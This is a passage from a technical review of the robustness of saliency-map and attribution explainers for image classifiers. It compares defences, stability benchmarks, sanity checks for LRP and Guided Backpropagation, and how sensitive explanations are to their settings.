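The attack was also weak. It took only ten steps, compared with 50 in Wang and colleagues' tests. On the ResNet-50 with the high learning rate, the attack moved the gradient map by 0.10, while random perturbations moved it by 0.15. The worst perturbation of a given size must move the map at least as much as the average random one, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed the most damaging ones.

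Results on smaller images were mixed. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the high rate lowered the gradient map's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and using softplus from the start lowered it to 0.08. Integrated Gradients became slightly less stable, with its sensitivity rising from 0.11 to 0.14. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch and leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

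The method can also make explanations less stable when they use a transformer's attention weights as importance scores. Softmax makes these weights add up to 1, so they can't change much while they stay spread almost evenly over the image. A high learning rate lets them concentrate on a few patches. For attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, sensitivity on Imagenette rose from 0.12 to 0.35. But the ordinary network's maps were stable because they contained almost no information. Its attention was almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27.

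Replacing softmax with an attention mechanism that does not force the weights to add up to 1 restored some of the benefit. With this change, the high learning rate lowered rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17, but another attention-based explainer got worse. The replacement requires a new architecture, so a developer could not reuse existing pretrained weights.

### How the two approaches compare

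| | Explainer-side defences | Model-side defences |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ranges from queries only (such as RISE with a pixel certificate) to full access (such as SmoothGrad) | Control of training |
| Extra cost at training | None for the model, though some methods need a data generator or autoencoder | Ranges from none (higher learning rate) to about four times the usual time |
| Extra cost per explanation | Often 10 to 200 times a plain explanation | None |
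| Effect on accuracy | None | Ranges from a gain to a loss of several percentage points |
| Guarantee | Certificates, mostly for invisibly small changes | No limit tight enough to use |
| Threat covered | Input manipulation, and misleading models for some methods | Input manipulation |
| Several explainers at once | Each explainer needs its own smoothing or redesign | Most gradient-based explainers benefit |

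Whether a training penalty or SmoothGrad takes less computation depends on how many explanations people need. Suppose a developer trains on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 50 passes, and a penalty quadruples the work. That adds the equivalent of 7.5 million ordinary training steps on single images. SmoothGrad with 50 copies adds 49 gradient computations per explanation, so the penalty takes less computation overall after roughly 150,000 explanations. A bank that explains every decision may reach that number, but SmoothGrad takes less for an auditor who checks a few hundred.

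There is good evidence that model-side defences help several gradient-based explainers at once. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-50, the higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of all six explainers they tried, including Grad-CAM (from 0.22 to 0.05) and Integrated Gradients (from 0.10 to 0.05). None of the four papers tested query-only explainers such as RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP. Switching explainers can also reduce sensitivity more than retraining does. Guided Backpropagation had a sensitivity of 0.03 on the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.10 for the gradient map on the model trained at the higher learning rate.

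A developer can use both approaches. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work that attributes the quality of explanations to the trained model as well as the explainer. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adding SmoothGrad to an SSR network reduced the cosine distance from 0.15 to 0.12, but the rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Wang and Kong later found, similarly, that smoothing did little for the rankings of networks already trained for robustness. Someone who reports only the top few features may therefore gain nothing from combining the two approaches.

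The approaches differ most in the threats they cover. Sarpong and Commey prescribe a different remedy for each kind of manipulation. They recommend limiting how fast an explanation can change to counter altered inputs, and keeping queries close to real data to counter misleading models. Model-side defences offer only the first of these remedies.

A dishonest supplier could even use these training methods to produce misleading explanations. ATEX steers the gradient towards whichever direction the trainer chooses, and the procedure doesn't require that direction to come from an honest SmoothGrad map. A false direction would damage predictions if it conflicted with real data, but the supplier has much more freedom off-manifold. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a similar point about honest developers, whose maps can be very stable and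 still highlight a misleading region. It proposes training the model so that its explanations agree with annotations and stay stable under attack, which requires somebody to decide in advance which features the model should use.

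## Which explainers stayed stable, and whether their stability can be trusted

Published tests disagree on which explainers are the most stable. The table below compares the main tests, with the most stable explainer first in each row. The last two rows come from *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) and *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

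| Test | Perturbation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Random noise, CIFAR-10 | Pearson correlation | LRP 0.91, Guided Backpropagation 0.78, Integrated Gradients 0.53, gradient 0.32 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Worst of 50 random changes, ImageNet | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Smoothed Guided Backpropagation 0.41, smoothed gradient 0.59, Integrated Gradients 0.93, gradient 1.16 |
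| Decker and colleagues | 50 random changes, ImageNet | Max-sensitivity | Best single explainer: Guided Backpropagation on three networks, SmoothGrad on two |
| Pixel certificate | Gaussian noise, ImageNet | Share of pixels certified at the input layer | RISE, then LRP; almost none for the gradient or Guided Backpropagation |
| Levine and colleagues | Attack, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of the top quarter | Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad and Quadratic SmoothGrad, then SmoothGrad |
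| Wang and Kong | Attack, CIFAR-10 | Share of top features kept | Smoothed Integrated Gradients 53%, Integrated Gradients 47%, SmoothGrad 39%, gradient 34% |
| High-learning-rate study | Attack, Imagenette | Distance between scaled maps (lower is better) | Guided Backpropagation 0.03, Integrated Gradients 0.10, Grad-CAM 0.22, gradient 0.61 |
| *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* | Attack, three tabular datasets | Top-8 overlap | SmoothGrad first on two, Integrated Gradients on one |
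| Kamath and colleagues | Random change to every pixel, ImageNet | Top-K overlap | Gradient 0.38, Integrated Gradients 0.26, LRP 0.10 |
| Kiourti and colleagues | Generated images with a similar output | Average distance between maps | SmoothGrad second; Integrated Gradients low |

The plain gradient ranks last or nearly last in most of these tests, and smoothing usually improves it. Little else is consistent across the tests, and LRP ranks first in one and last in another. Guided Backpropagation was the most stable explainer under one attack, but the pixel certificate's vote labelled almost none of the pixels in its explanations.

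The stability ranking of explainers can change with the dataset, even when the attack and measure stay the same. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Integrated Gradients kept 95% of its top eight features on COMPAS, more than SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, but on Adult it kept 72%, less than either.

### When a small shift counts as instability

Kamath and colleagues argue that much of the apparent fragility comes from how it is measured. Suppose an explainer highlights a vertical line one pixel wide, and after a tiny change to the image it highlights the line next to it. The top-K overlap is zero, although a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

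Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as kept if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. When they attacked Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary overlap was near 40%, but overlap with a one-pixel tolerance was above 90%. They also propose choosing top pixels that are spread out, so that one small region cannot supply all of them.

The next table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet after a random change to every pixel. GradSHAP is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

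| Explainer | Top-K overlap | Within three pixels | Within three pixels, spread-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the gradient drops from first place to fourth, and the gap between LRP and the rest nearly closes. But a tolerance of three pixels is generous. Two unrelated maps, each with 1,000 top pixels scattered at random over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, would share only about 2% of those pixels, yet about 62% of one map's top pixels would lie within three pixels of one of the other's. Chance therefore raises the score of a grainy map much more than that of a map whose top pixels sit in one cluster. This may be why LRP gains so much when the top pixels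 have to be spread out.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-K overlap. The 70% includes people who thought the two maps differed but both fitted the image, so the survey only weakly supports the claim that viewers see no change.

Tolerating a shift of a few pixels makes sense for a heat map, but a similar tolerance makes no sense for a loan application, where the field next to "income" may be "sex".

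### Similar inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues object to how stability tests choose their inputs. Most tests treat two images as similar if their pixel values are close, but a fragile model may give them very different outputs, and then the explanations ought to differ. In one of their examples, the model misclassified about half of the copies of an image when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added, and 85% when the limit was 0.06.

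They therefore count an image x̃ as similar to x only if it meets two conditions:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

F_y is the model's raw score for the predicted class y, before it is converted to a probability. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such images, so a lower OSR means a more stable explainer.

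The method finds similar images by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of x, and extra terms in the training loss control the class score and keep the prediction the same. Each image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

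The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither. For each dataset, Kiourti and colleagues trained one model properly and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. The two models' accuracies were 99% and 69% on MNIST, 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, and 95% and 77% on the X-rays.

An existing sensitivity measure ranked the explainers differently for the good and bad models. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both models every time. SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient had low stability and higher fidelity.

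Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order as a sign that OSR measures the explainer and not the model. The order may instead come from their formula for OSR. Unlike Yeh and colleagues and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), they do not scale the maps to a common length, so SmoothGrad may look stable on any model because averaging shrinks its scores.

The condition on outputs is also loose. The examples use δ = 5, and if the score of a class falls by 5 while its only rival's score stays the same, a probability of 99.9% becomes 87%. The published loss seems to contradict the definition, because its penalty is largest when the class score stays the same or rises, and drops to zero once the score has fallen by δ. This may be a misprint, since the generated images shown are within the limit. OSR is also an average, so it is a poor measure of resistance to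 an attacker, who needs only one image that works.

### Two meanings of fidelity

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing makes an explanation both more stable and more accurate, which seems to contradict the finding that SmoothGrad ranked last for fidelity. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things.

Kiourti and colleagues set random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlate the sum of those pixels' scores with the fall in the model's output. On MNIST, each group contains half the image's pixels. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure multiplies each score by the change in its pixel before summing.

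A linear model shows how much the choice of faithfulness test matters. For f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), with a baseline of zero, the gradient map is (2, 1). SmoothGrad gives the same map because the gradient is the same everywhere. This map has an infidelity of zero. But removing the first feature lowers the output by 2, and removing the second lowers it by 10. When the test removes one feature at a time, the map's scores have a correlation of −1 with these drops, the worst possible result. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient both give (2, 10), for a correlation of 1.

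Kiourti and colleagues' test therefore favours explainers that multiply by the input. This doesn't fully explain SmoothGrad's low score, because the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input either and still scored higher. Too much noise may be one cause, since heavy smoothing also raised infidelity in Yeh and colleagues' MNIST experiment.

An explainer's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test images are noisy. Gan and colleagues' median method made RISE's maps slightly less accurate on the original images but much more accurate on noisy ones. They suggest that unsmoothed explanations may overfit to artefacts of the exact input. If so, testing on the original images rewards details that disappear under noise. The original images are still the better test for an auditor who wants to know what drove the output for one exact image, while noisy images are more useful for finding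 out what the model generally responds to in such images.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

An explainer can also be stable because it ignores part of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This erases what the network learned, so the attribution maps should change a great deal.

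The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model. When the Integrated Gradients scores kept their signs, their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began, but the outline of the object remained visible when the signs were removed, as they are in many heat maps.

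In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in that study that made Guided Backpropagation look unaffected even by changes to the early layers. Their corrected maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer, which distinguishes between classes. They found the same weakness in several versions of LRP and explained how it arises.

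One popular LRP rule passes back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the rule sends 60% of each neuron's relevance to the matching neuron below and 40% to the other one. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

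Negative contributions can prevent it. If the shares were 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the two explanations would move further apart at every layer. The effect on LRP therefore depends on the rule, where α and β are the weights on positive and negative contributions:

| LRP rule | Result in Sixt and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|
| Plain rule (LRP-z) | No convergence; equals Input × Gradient in simple ReLU networks |
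| α = 1, β = 0 (positive only) | Fast convergence; almost the same map for every class |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Convergence |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, still considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Plain rule for dense layers, α–β rule for convolutions | On VGG-16, later layers change the local brightness of the map but not its details; on ResNet-50, convergence remains |

For one picture, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the other explainers with a modified backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided convergence, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

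These results cast doubt on some of the best scores in the first table. In Dombrowski and colleagues' test, LRP scored 0.91 and Input × Gradient 0.44, so the test almost certainly did not use LRP's plain rule. If it used a converging rule, part of LRP's stability came from ignoring the layers that make the final decision. Readers can conclude little from a test of LRP unless they know which rule it used.

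*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives one explanation for the behaviour of both Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP. In a ReLU network, the active neurons are those whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. Ordinary backpropagation adds these weights with both positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. If the explainer discards the negative terms, the sum points towards the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the map is approximately a copy of the image.

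An explainer that returned the image itself would be very hard to manipulate, because an invisible change to the image would also be invisible in the map. Large noise would show up in the map too, which may be why Guided Backpropagation did well under small perturbations and badly in the pixel certificate's noisier test. The theorem covers only random weights, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such maps are useful in trained networks because they show which parts of the input the network uses. Showing those parts is less informative than scoring how much each pixel mattered to the chosen class.

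### The case for LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's original developers, reply to these criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that an explanation should change when the weights do, but object to ranking explainers by how much their explanations change.

The simplest argument is that noise gets the best score. The usual comparison uses SSIM, which is close to zero for two unrelated noisy maps, so an explainer that produced random dots would pass perfectly. Gradient maps are grainy and benefit from the same effect.

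Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing the upper layers preserves much of a network's behaviour. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When they randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so an accurate explanation should also stay similar. Even without skip connections, strongly active channels tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the strong group's randomly weighted contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

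Finally, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

The reply weakens randomization as a way to rank explainers, but it does not apply to the cat and spaniel result, because that comparison randomizes nothing and the two classes have different scores. The blurring test can't show whether a map depends on the class either, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that marks the object will do well whichever class it is supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues also cite a stricter test, which retrains the network after removing the top pixels. In that test, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both did worse than a random choice of pixels.

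Other work partly supports each side. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In that setting, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both passed the randomization test and highlighted the correct object. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every explainer that left the gradient unmodified was sensitive to random weights. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failed sanity checks as the typical problem with modified backward passes. An auditor can check a particular case with little effort by asking for maps of two different classes on the same image. If the maps match, they can't explain why the model chose one class over the other.

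### Seeds, patch sizes and other settings

Explanations can change even when the input and the model stay the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of common explainers on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. LIME often gave a different map when they changed only the random seed, which controls its sampling. By one measure of accuracy, changing the number of regions into which LIME divides the image caused about 130 times as much variation as changing the seed.

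Occlusion maps depend on the size of the blank square. With a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels hid too little of the ball to affect the prediction, so the map came out blank. With a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares made the important area look bigger than the ball. Choosing the right size requires knowing how large the relevant object is.

None of the tests in the first table covers this kind of instability. A dishonest supplier can also easily exploit it by trying many seeds and settings and publishing the most convenient map. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the settings before seeing any explanations, and can average over several seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

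Bansal and colleagues also found a problem with smoothing, which can make two networks' explanations more similar even though the networks themselves have not changed. They compared maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 with the gradient map of an adversarially trained one. In one example, the SSIM with that gradient map was 0.52 for the ordinary network's plain gradient, 0.74 for its SmoothGrad map with 800 samples, and 0.76 for its Guided Backpropagation map.

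Ye and Farnia consider nearly the same effect a benefit, because they want maps that depend less on chance differences in training. They say that a scientist looking for a pattern in the data wants what separately trained networks have in common, while a developer investigating one network's mistake needs the details peculiar to that network. An auditor usually needs those details too. Ye and Farnia add that their kind of stability does not imply resistance to an attacker.

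### When stability costs nothing

Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. If the model is robust, its explanations are stable with no loss of faithfulness. If it isn't, smoothing gives strictly more stable explanations, but they may be less faithful.

The linear model above is an example of the first case, because smoothing leaves its gradient map unchanged. The sine model is an example of the second, because smoothing removes its ripple, although that loss matters only to someone who needs to know about the ripple.

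Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Its explanations were steadier under most changes of settings, but LIME's were not consistently so. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training protects against small changes to pixels, whereas LIME blanks out whole regions. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training made the gradient map less stable on ImageNet when measured by top-K overlap, which fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

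*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. Yeh and colleagues partly support this by showing that an unstable map of a steady model must be wrong for some nearby input. Instability can therefore be a good reason to reject an explanation, but a stable explanation may still be wrong.
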